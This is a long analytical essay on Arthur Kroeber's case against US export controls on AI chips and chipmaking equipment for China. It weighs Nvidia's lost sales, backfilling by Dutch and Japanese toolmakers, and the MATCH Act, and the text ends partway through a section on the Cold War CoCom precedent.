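# Arthur Kroeber on the economic and alliance costs of US technology controls

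## Kroeber, the US controls and his case against them

Arthur Kroeber analyzes the Chinese economy and founded Gavekal Dragonomics, a China research firm. He criticizes US export controls on China, which forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how or require a government license for it. Since 2018 Washington has aimed these controls mainly at chipmaking equipment and AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Kroeber thinks the controls will not stop China's technological rise, and that the United States should put its effort into building its own capacity.

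Kroeber first went to China in 1985 and lived there more or less full time until 2015. According to Gavekal's profile of him, *Arthur Kroeber*, he worked as a journalist in Asia for 15 years before co-founding Dragonomics in Beijing in 2002. Dragonomics merged with the financial services company Gavekal in 2011, and he has been head of research since. Many university courses use his book *China's Economy: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016, second edition 2020). His firm sells its research, and the book's website describes him as an adviser to financial, corporate and government clients. Some of those clients presumably have a financial stake in trade with China, which is relevant when weighing his views but doesn't make them wrong.

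Kroeber's fullest public statements on the controls are an essay and a long interview, both from 2025. He wrote the essay, *The Real China Model*, with Dan Wang for Foreign Affairs (September/October 2025). The interview, *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, is with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Wang covered US technology restrictions for Kroeber's firm, Gavekal, from 2017 to 2023, according to the Hoover Institution's *Dan Wang*. Gavekal makes public only the abstracts of the notes Kroeber writes for clients.

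### How the controls work

The basic tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US goods without a license. It covers organizations by name, which leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which the telecoms company Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. The department never listed Honor, so it could resume working with American suppliers.

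Washington first showed how much damage a cutoff could do in April 2018, when it barred the telecoms equipment maker ZTE from buying US components. It did this through a denial order, which is separate from an Entity List entry. The stated reason was that ZTE had broken a settlement over earlier sanctions violations. ZTE depended on American chips and software for roughly 30% of its supply chain, according to *The Complete Timeline of US-China Technology Decoupling*, and the order threatened its survival. The Trump administration then made a deal to spare the company, which left observers such as Stratechery, in *China, Leverage, and Values*, wondering how far the trade dispute was involved.

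The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which stopped American suppliers from selling to it without a license, but foreign factories could still make its chips. In 2020 the department restricted those factories too, using the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Every advanced chip factory relies on some American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all of them. A Taiwanese factory that uses US machines to make a chip for Huawei, for example, needs a US license.

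The rules of October 7, 2022 went further and covered China as a whole. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes four layers, each of which blocks a way around the one before. The first is a ban on selling AI chips to China. With that ban alone, Nvidia's customers there would have switched to Chinese chip designers, so the rules also restrict American software for designing such chips and use the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making them for Chinese firms. China might then make the chips at home, so the rules restrict chipmaking equipment. China might also try to build that equipment itself, so the rules restrict the American components that go into it.

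The chip rule applied to processors that passed both 300 trillion operations per second and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS. The connection speed threshold excluded chips for game consoles and targeted those that work together by the thousand in data centers. For processor factories, the controls covered equipment for roughly the 16-nanometer generation and newer. Sellers could apply for a license, but the controls were in practice a ban because officials told sellers to expect a refusal.

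The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and also negotiated parallel equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan. The second Trump administration first blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it along with the stronger H200. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again, restricting Chinese developers' ability to rent US computing power in overseas data centers. Kroeber's 2025 criticisms therefore address somewhat different controls from those now in place.

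### The argument, premise by premise

Kroeber told Patel that if another government able to run the country replaced the Communist Party, it would still want a strong military and would still try to meet China's core technology needs from domestic production, as every Chinese government since the mid-19th century has. Chinese elites concluded from the Opium Wars that the country had lost because it had fallen behind technologically, and that catching up was the central task. Kroeber calls US policy "an accelerant" of this existing tendency. He thinks Beijing redoubled its efforts to replace foreign technology because it saw that Washington wanted to hold it back and had some ability to do so.

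Supporters of the controls accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion. David Feith, a former senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, made their case to a Senate committee in June 2026 in *AI and the American Dream*. He argued that China came to dominate solar power, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable US controls to provoke it, so relaxing the chip controls would only subsidize a drive for self-reliance that is going ahead anyway. Kroeber's premise that any Chinese government would seek self-reliance also conflicts with the position of some of his allies in the debate, who want to sell China chips to keep it dependent on American ones. If he is right, that dependence won't last. The two sides still disagree about how much the controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance, and Kroeber gives no figure in either the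 essay or the interview.

Kroeber also points to the size of the economic relationship between the US and China. The Soviet Union never accounted for more than about 1% of US trade, he says, and there was almost no investment between the two countries. China's share peaked at 17% about ten years before the interview, and he thinks it has barely fallen if one counts Chinese goods that arrive through third countries. American companies have $600 billion or more invested in China. He argues that anyone who wants a new Cold War has to explain how to cut this trade and investment to nearly zero. He also rejects the idea of an anti-China bloc, because 140 countries trade more with China than with the United States. His examples are Southeast Asia and Latin America. He doesn't discuss the Netherlands or Japan, whose equipment makers matter far more to the chip controls.

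These are good reasons against a general economic break, but weaker ones against a ban on a few products, which is what officials said they were imposing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard". The phrase, which Mastanduno (2025) discusses in a study of Cold War controls, meant cutting off advanced technology of military relevance and letting other trade go on. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China the best AI chips is like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). His comparison holds if the chips are as dangerous as rockets, even if the two economies are closely linked, and Kroeber's trade figures have no bearing on how dangerous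 the chips are.

Patel then proposed a bargain in which China would have solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries, while the United States would keep AI and semiconductors. Kroeber answered that many people in China would say they want all of it and can have it. He thinks no strategy is viable if it depends on China accepting "arbitrary limits on what it can do", since Americans would never accept such limits themselves. This seems right as a reply to Patel's bargain, but export controls don't require China's consent. They are meant to work even if China objects and spends heavily to get around them, so the argument also needs evidence that China does get around them.

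He and Wang try to supply it in their Foreign Affairs essay. They judge the success of the controls "mixed at best", pointing to Huawei's recovery, the progress of the chipmaker SMIC and the rise of the AI company DeepSeek. They write that US restrictions set off a "Sputnik moment" in China, and that Washington is sending "lawyers into an engineering fight". These examples show that the controls failed to break the companies, but Kroeber and Wang don't try to answer the harder question of how far the companies would have got with free access to American technology.

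Wang and Kroeber want the United States to focus on what they call deep infrastructure, the physical systems and human skills that let a country invent things and make them in quantity. They put electricity first, calling for more nuclear, gas and renewable generation, battery storage and high-voltage lines. They also want easier construction permits, generous public funding of basic research, and immigration rules that let companies hire the best people from anywhere, because much practical manufacturing knowledge is now found abroad. In the interview, Kroeber added a proposal few in Washington would support, that the United States invite Chinese manufacturers to invest there under close regulation and learn from them, as China once learned from foreign firms.

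That program does not require lifting the controls. In the essay, Wang and Kroeber call for an end to President Trump's tariffs but not to export controls, which they say Washington relies on too much. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and should be combined with investment at home. Wang and Kroeber argue mostly that the policy doesn't work. They don't estimate how much it reduces American sales or strains alliances, so those figures have to come from other sources.

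### The security case

Kroeber concedes to the other side that dual-use technology is "a legitimate concern". A few decades ago, he told Patel, governments could separate civilian technologies from military ones and watch the small group that served both purposes. "Now basically everything is dual use," he said. He was explaining why Washington fears Chinese investment and the data that might flow out of American factories, but the point applies at least as well to chips. This is awkward for both camps, because there is no obvious place to put Sullivan's fence if nearly everything has military uses, and selling only to civilians isn't realistic if nobody can tell a civilian buyer from a military one.

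Experience with narrower bans supports that second thought. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers. According to CSIS, shell companies bought the chips instead, and one of the centers kept using them to build world-leading machines. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes the problem worse because it aims to give the armed forces the best commercial technology. The Biden administration concluded that it could keep these chips from the Chinese military only by stopping all sales of them to China.

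By then its aims went beyond the military. Sullivan wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies (quoted in Enodo Economics, 2023). For AI, supporters think the lead depends chiefly on computing power. Feith grants that China has the engineers, the energy and the capable companies, but argues that it falls short on chips. He told the senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of the shortage. Feith, who was arguing for tougher laws, also said that smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power. The controls evidently make chips hard to get in China, since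 people would otherwise have little reason to smuggle them, but large numbers still get through.

Kroeber's recent notes are closer to Feith's view on this point. In 2025 he and Wang wrote that Chinese language models were "at most, six months" behind the American leaders and that the gap was shrinking. On November 30, 2026, in its abstract of a note by Kroeber and his colleague Laila Khawaja, Gavekal described Chinese developers as "falling farther behind the American frontier labs". In its abstract of another of their notes earlier that month, Gavekal said Chinese AI companies were already struggling to get enough advanced chips. Gavekal also attributes the widening gap to the American labs' crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and to the trouble Chinese companies have making money from their models. The abstracts don't show whether any of this has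 changed Kroeber's verdict on the controls.

### What an AI lead is worth

If the controls do hold China back by some months, whether that justifies their costs depends on how much the delay matters, and the two sides disagree widely about that. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes the general point in an issue brief that different forecasts of AI progress support different export-control policies.

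Kroeber told Patel that the subject is "a little bit beyond my realm of competence", and he doesn't pretend to understand AI very well. His guess as an economist is that the large models are a substrate, and that most of the economic benefit will come from the applications people build on them. He draws on Amar Bhidé's book *The Venturesome Economy*, which stresses the back-and-forth between what producers offer and what consumers turn out to want. On that basis he gives the United States a fairly strong edge, because its companies can try things out across most of the world while Chinese companies work inside a "walled garden".

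If Kroeber is right, a few months' lead in models has some value, but not enough to make lost sales unimportant. But applications need chips, so a country short of computing power will be slower to spread them. Kroeber partly accepts this. When Patel suggested that China's scarce chips were spread among too many companies, Kroeber agreed that this was a fair point and said the constraint would disappear if China could solve its chip problem quickly.

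Many supporters of the controls have quite different expectations of AI, based on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Labs already do this in part. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that the full version, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many China hawks hold that whoever achieves it first could gain a decisive lead, since better models would speed up the research that produces still better ones. The United States would then have only a short time to use its advantage in computing power, and some billions in lost chip sales would look trivial. Supporters also argue that if such systems are dangerous enough that American labs ought to slow down, doing so would be too risky unless China slowed down too.

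Jensen Huang of Nvidia regards recursive self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development, and thinks tighter controls would waste a chance to keep China using American chips. Kroeber doesn't discuss self-improvement in the essay or the interview. This is a real gap in his case, because it is the one consideration that could justify almost any commercial cost.

Rhodium's analysts, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimate that under looser controls the United States would have at most seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would fall to five, or to three if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Strict enforcement would raise the 2027 ratio to twelve. By 2030 it could reach seventeen if China's chip production grows slowly, but only five if it grows fast, the same ratio as under loose controls with slow growth. If Kroeber is right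 that controls act as an accelerant, they might help bring about that fast growth and lose much of their effect by 2030. For someone who expects full self-improvement before then, the wider gap before 2030 could still justify strict controls.

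## Nvidia and the sales that US chip designers lose

Lost sales are the easiest cost of the controls to measure in dollars, and Nvidia has reported the largest of any chip designer. In early 2025 the company was selling Chinese customers the H20, a data center chip it had weakened to stay within existing US limits. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license too, and gave it no grace period to sell its inventory.

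Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy. Fortune (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the charge was smaller because the company had reused some of the materials.

The lost revenue was larger than the charge. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April before the rule took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter. Adding the charge to the lost revenue would count some of the loss twice, because the charge is largely the cost of chips whose sale would have brought in that revenue.

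The $8 billion is Nvidia's own estimate of the orders it would otherwise have had. One analyst on the call said it was roughly $3 billion more than most people had thought. Nvidia opposed the rule, so it had some reason to give a large number, although Kress tied the figure to orders the company had planned for. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, lost much less. It warned in April 2025 of charges of up to $800 million on its MI308, a chip also made for China, and in May it estimated that it would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue that year.

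### From the H20 to the remote-access rule

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% share.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would judge H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. A company's shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its US sales of that chip. The government planned to collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips, which come from Taiwan, entered the United States for testing on their way to China.

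Nvidia has gained little from either permission. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. In both August and November 2026, the company left data center chips for China out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter, so it evidently wasn't counting on H200 sales there.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in data centers abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how large sites in Malaysia became a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, and argues that the US government had chosen to allow this. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close this route by requiring licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", explains that the requirement covers advanced chips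 in centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

This route makes Nvidia's losses harder to count. Nvidia sold the chips in those data centers, so some of the Chinese demand that disappeared from its China figures presumably came back as sales to Malaysia. Smuggling has a similar effect, because the chips are sold before they are smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Nvidia's missing China revenue therefore overstates what it lost in 2025 and most of 2026. For the same reason, the November rule could cost it sales that the earlier bans did not.

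### Does less revenue mean less research?

Critics of the controls fear that lost sales leave American chip designers with less money for research, which weakens their technical lead, while Chinese competitors face no American competition at home. Kress told analysts that losing China would hurt Nvidia and "benefit our foreign competitors in China and worldwide".

The first part of this can be worked out roughly from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia (2026) gives its revenue for the quarter to July 2025 as $46.7 billion, so the lost $8 billion was equal to about 17% of sales. Research and development cost $4.3 billion, or 9.2% of revenue. If research rises and falls in proportion to revenue, the loss to research was

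$8.0 billion × 9.2% ≈ $0.73 billion

in a single quarter. That would be a serious cut if Nvidia had made it.

But assuming that research spending rises in proportion to revenue overstates the critics' case. A year later Nvidia's revenue had reached $96.2 billion and its research spending $7.1 billion, so research had fallen to 7.3% of revenue. Research spending rose by less than six cents for each extra dollar of revenue over that year. At that rate, another $8 billion in sales would have added about $450 million to research spending.

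A lack of money probably did not limit Nvidia's research, either. In the quarter to July 2025, when it sold no H20s in China, the company spent $9.7 billion buying back its own shares, about 13 times the research money it supposedly lost. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses, including research. A company with that much spare cash can pay for any project it thinks worth doing, and most of the cost of the lost sales falls on its shareholders. Washington's own terms would also have taken more from Nvidia than the supposed loss of research money, since a 25% charge on $8 billion of sales is $2 billion.

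A better version of the argument is about incentives. Companies spend more on a new chip when they can sell it in more places, whether or not they are short of cash. Kress expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it and put the usual 7.3% of those sales into research, it would add about $3.7 billion a year, or 14%, to the roughly $27 billion a year it was spending in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. That increase is worth having, but it is close to an upper limit because it assumes Nvidia takes the whole market. The argument is stronger for smaller chip designers that have to fund research out of current sales.

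US controls could strengthen Chinese competitors even if they didn't reduce Nvidia's research budget. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the same analysts that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He was arguing that developers who can't get Nvidia's chips will learn to write software for Chinese ones, and that this software will help sell Chinese chips in other countries. He added that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad".

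That cost would take years to appear and wouldn't show up in Nvidia's accounts as a loss from the controls. It seems to me the more serious half of the case, though it depends on whether Chinese companies such as Huawei can make enough chips to fill the gap.

### If the chips are scarce anyway

All of these calculations assume that chips not sold to China go unsold. When customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell to them instead, and the loss shrinks towards zero.

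The H20s in Nvidia's stock in April 2025 were designed for China, and Kress said in May that they had no market anywhere else. But over the next two months or so, Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. Most of the stock did not sell that quickly, so Nvidia did lose money on existing chips.

Nvidia can still order a different model in place of chips it hasn't yet had made. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that demand for AI infrastructure continued to exceed the company's expectations and that "the clouds are sold out". Filling a Chinese order then mostly uses factory capacity that could have filled an American or European one. Selling to China might even leave Nvidia worse off if it had to give the government 25% of the proceeds and could have sold to someone else at full price.

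The results since then fit this account. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Sales of the H20 had nearly vanished by the start of that year, so a recovery in sales to China can't explain the growth. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, again assuming no revenue from data center chips in China.

Nvidia's fast growth doesn't prove that it lost nothing, since it might have grown even faster with sales to China. The objection holds only while supply limits Nvidia's sales, and only if the chips for China would have used the same factory lines and memory as its other chips. Nvidia is working to end the shortage. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Once supply catches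 up, losing Chinese orders will reduce Nvidia's total sales. On Kress's estimate of the market, Nvidia would then be giving up at most $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The current loss is probably much closer to zero.

Supporters of the controls can also argue that when chips are scarce, each one that goes to China is one that an American AI company can't buy. The January 2026 cap on volumes makes more sense as a response to this concern than as a security measure.

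### Beijing's own refusals

The H20's brief return comes close to testing how much of the loss Washington caused. In August 2025, when US licenses were available again, Nvidia left the H20 out of its official forecast because of "geopolitical issues", Fortune reported. Kress still thought Nvidia could sell up to $5 billion worth in the next quarter, but it sold about $50 million. In November, Kress told analysts that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

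Beijing contributed a good deal to these lost sales. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and opposes the controls, notes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the Chinese government has been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips while promoting domestic substitutes. He also cites the $47 billion state semiconductor fund that China launched in May 2024. Mueller thinks the controls are creating the competitor Washington fears. But if Beijing wants Nvidia out of the market anyway, lifting the controls would bring back fewer sales than critics suggest.

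Kroeber's case has the same difficulty. If, as he argues, any Chinese government would seek self-reliance, Nvidia would eventually have lost much of its Chinese business anyway, and the controls are to blame only for the sales it lost early. This makes the controls look less effective, as Kroeber wants to show, but it also makes their cost to Nvidia look smaller.

There are two reasons not to blame Beijing too much. First, Washington was offering a deliberately weakened chip, and Kress complained that the rules still kept Nvidia from shipping more competitive ones. Chinese companies evidently wanted Nvidia's better chips, since they rented them in Malaysia. Second, Beijing's discouragement was partly a reaction to American policy, if Kroeber is right that the controls accelerated the drive for self-reliance. It is risky to depend on a supplier whose government can cut off sales without notice.

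Washington caused the lost sales between April and July 2025, because Chinese customers had been buying and then legally couldn't. After that, both the US and Chinese governments hindered sales, and the sales figures alone can't show how much each one cost Nvidia.

### Kroeber on Huang's departure and return

Kroeber's recent published comments on Nvidia come from notes he wrote with Laila Khawaja. In the public abstract of their November 12 note (Gavekal Technologies, 2026), they expected a scandal at the company to bring down Huang. They thought the big risk was that investigators might find Nvidia had colluded in illegally moving AI chips from Singapore to China. They also saw a good chance that Congress would soon tighten the controls.

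Huang lost his post, and Kress took over as interim chief executive. Nvidia was still ruling out his return when it published its results, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026). On November 23 Nvidia reinstated him. The board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. It had set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer. The board's investigation and the government's inquiries continue.

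Huang had been the leading business opponent of the controls. On November 16 Kroeber's colleagues AJ Cortese and Khawaja wrote that his fall had shifted power in Washington to those who want tighter restrictions. In their November 25 note, Kroeber and Khawaja wrote that his reinstatement had "once again scrambled the picture", including for the China hawks' efforts to limit the flow of technology. They did not say in the note's abstract, where this appeared, which side would gain. By November 30 the first of their questions for the coming year was how much tighter the controls would get.

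Other observers don't expect his return to undo the shift. Nanos and colleagues wrote that "the status quo is not coming back". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in early December that scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely both at the White House and in Congress (EconoTimes, *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*, 2026).

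None of Kroeber's abstracts estimates how much American companies have lost, and no estimate of his has turned up elsewhere. The abstract closest to his argument about self-reliance covers the effects of Huang's removal and the remote-access rule, and Gavekal Technologies lists it without an author. It predicts that Beijing will accept some harm from tighter controls if the controls get Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips faster.

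## Equipment makers and the pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

When Washington stops Nvidia from selling an AI chip to China, no Dutch or Japanese company has a comparable one to offer, but foreign companies can sometimes replace American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The six largest equipment suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan. Some of them make competing machines, and others could develop them. Backfilling is when a foreign supplier takes sales that export controls have forced an American supplier to give up.

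Suppose a US toolmaker is about to sell $100 million of machines to a Chinese chip factory, and a Japanese rival makes machines that do the same job.

| | US toolmaker sells | Japanese toolmaker sells | Chinese factory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $100 million | nothing | the machines |
| US ban alone | nothing | $100 million | the machines |
| Joint ban | nothing | nothing | no machines |

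If the United States acts alone, it gives up a $100 million sale and China's capacity stays the same, so Washington has to ask Tokyo to give up the sale too. The Japanese company would then have to turn down a real contract on its own government's orders, though American officials can say it would lose only a windfall that US policy created. If Tokyo refuses, Washington can accept the loss, lift its own ban, or try to apply American law to Japanese machines.

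This argument fits Kroeber's view that Washington relies too much on controls, but it comes from others. CSIS, whose work on the subject mostly favors the controls, gives one of the more detailed accounts.

### Why Washington went first

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls before it reached any agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment because they expected controls, and Washington wanted to show allies that it wouldn't ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

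The rules listed 11 types of advanced equipment with no foreign substitute, so backfilling was not an immediate danger. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of these American specialties because developing rival machines would have cost billions for a small and unprofitable share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, that investment might have become profitable. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The new suppliers could then have competed with American companies outside China, so the eventual cost could have been much larger than the lost Chinese sales.

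In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US controls. Some officials called the result an "understanding" rather than a deal, and all three governments kept the terms quiet, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. The rules the Dutch and Japanese published later that year did not name China.

According to CSIS's sources, the two allies agreed to prevent backfilling and to restrict advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main kinds of lithography machine in 2019. The Dutch had already stopped licensing exports of the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet, to China that year. CSIS inferred that the new agreement also covered the next most advanced kind, immersion deep ultraviolet.

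American companies had almost no lithography sales to give up. The allies' companies therefore bore nearly all of the direct cost in lithography, even though Washington could present the ban on backfilling as a shared sacrifice.

### Have American toolmakers lost the most?

The technology analyst Paul Triolo argued in 2024 that US toolmakers were the biggest losers from the controls. The sales data in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, don't obviously support this. Allen found that the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. ASML and the two Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

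However, a company can sell more every year and still lose market share to a faster-growing competitor. The figures also don't show what the Americans would have sold without controls. Allen thinks the boom most likely happened because Chinese chipmakers bought machines early, before the next round of restrictions. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, said their Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. If Allen is right, the controls temporarily raised sales to China, and some of the loss would come only after his data end.

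The lasting loss might be modest. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If a Chinese factory can't make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea probably will, and it will need similar machines. Such replacement sales are less likely for older kinds of chip. Many companies outside China are wary of building factories for those because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so a toolmaker that loses a Chinese customer may not find a replacement elsewhere.

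American factory workers have a better claim than shareholders to be the losers. CSIS compared the three US companies' equipment sales to China with exports of such equipment from the United States to China. In 2016 sales were 1.1 times exports, but by 2024 they were 3.1 times exports. If nearly all of those exports came from the three companies, then the share of their China sales that left from American soil fell from

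1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 91% to 1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 32%

in eight years. Lower costs abroad may explain part of the shift. But industry sources told CSIS that much of it began as a legal way to avoid controls, which at first applied only to goods shipped from the United States. In 2020 Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive, told analysts that his company expected the new rules to affect tools it made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

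Washington could discourage this by applying its rules to machines made abroad, as it later did with the foreign direct product rule. That protects American jobs, but it also subjects factories in other countries to US law, which the allies object to.

### What limits the allies' cooperation

American controls require a license to send machines that are useful only for advanced chips to any factory in China. For machines that can make both old and new chips, the rule depends on the factory. Under the October 2022 rules, SMIC could not buy either kind for a plant making 14-nanometer chips, but it could still buy the second kind for its plants making older 28-nanometer chips.

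An ally can copy the first part by adding machines to a list. The second is harder, because the government has to block an ordinary product based on who is buying it and how they will use it. CSIS notes that many countries' export-control powers, including some American ones, apply only to weapons of mass destruction. For this reason, the Commerce Department took great care to connect Chinese chips with nuclear weapons and missiles. A government with narrower powers might have to find a similar connection or change its law.

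The resulting gap is a large part of the American complaint. Allen agrees that the 2023 Dutch and Japanese controls did not fully match the US ones. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said in November 2026 that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". Sefcovic may mean that companies are obeying European rules, while Americans are worried about sales that those rules allow.

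The allies also have a lot of money at stake. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reported that a bill in Congress put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Germany also has a stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are there.

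### The MATCH Act

US officials and lawmakers have become less patient with these differences. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, threatened unilateral action. A bipartisan group of House members went further on April 2, 2026, when they introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act.

The original bill gives allies 150 days to match American controls, extendable once by up to 90 days. If an ally misses the deadline, the US government must extend its own controls to that country's machines. The bill claims authority over any foreign machine with any controlled American content. It also covers any machine containing a chip designed or made with US technology, which nearly every modern machine has. Officials could instead restrict how toolmakers use essential American components.

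The restrictions would cover every immersion deep ultraviolet machine, regardless of performance. They would also stop repairs, training and software updates at factories run by companies such as SMIC and Huawei, so they would affect machines that China already owns. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt.

Later in April the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It set a deadline of 240 days, extendable by up to 60, and called for a presumption of denial for licenses rather than outright refusal. It would also have had a Commerce official write to the heads of foreign toolmakers about their obligations under US law and the penalties for violating it.

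The same draft forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied ones. This shows that Baumgartner wanted both to protect US toolmakers from backfilling and to hold China back. Congress is trying to reach the third row of the table above, without the ally's agreement if necessary.

By early December the bill was close to passing. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including it and two other chip bills in the annual defense package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The agreed version again sets a 150-day deadline. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban.

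If President Trump signed the package at the end of December, the allies would have until about the end of May 2027. Chinese factories would have the same five months to stockpile machines, and according to the original bill, any extension would increase this risk.

### The European response

The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress before Jetten announced his own direct appeal. Parliament argued that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

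On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Sefcovic said afterwards. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in showing the allies divided, but it was relaying a report by Politico.

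The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous" for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy. That is probably too strong if Dassen is right that ASML can sell its advanced machines elsewhere. But part of the loss would be permanent, because some Chinese factories for older chips have no obvious replacement as customers, and ASML could not replace the repair work on machines already in China with sales elsewhere.

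The objection to American jurisdiction would remain even if the loss were small. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on November 25 that his country must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). It is awkward for Washington to have a close ally criticize its policy in Beijing. So far the harm is diplomatic and hard to weigh against $9 billion or any other sum. It would become much more serious if the Dutch cooperated less on later controls.

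### The Cold War precedent

The last large attempt at joint controls was CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno studied it in 2025 for lessons about China. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the common control lists under its own laws.

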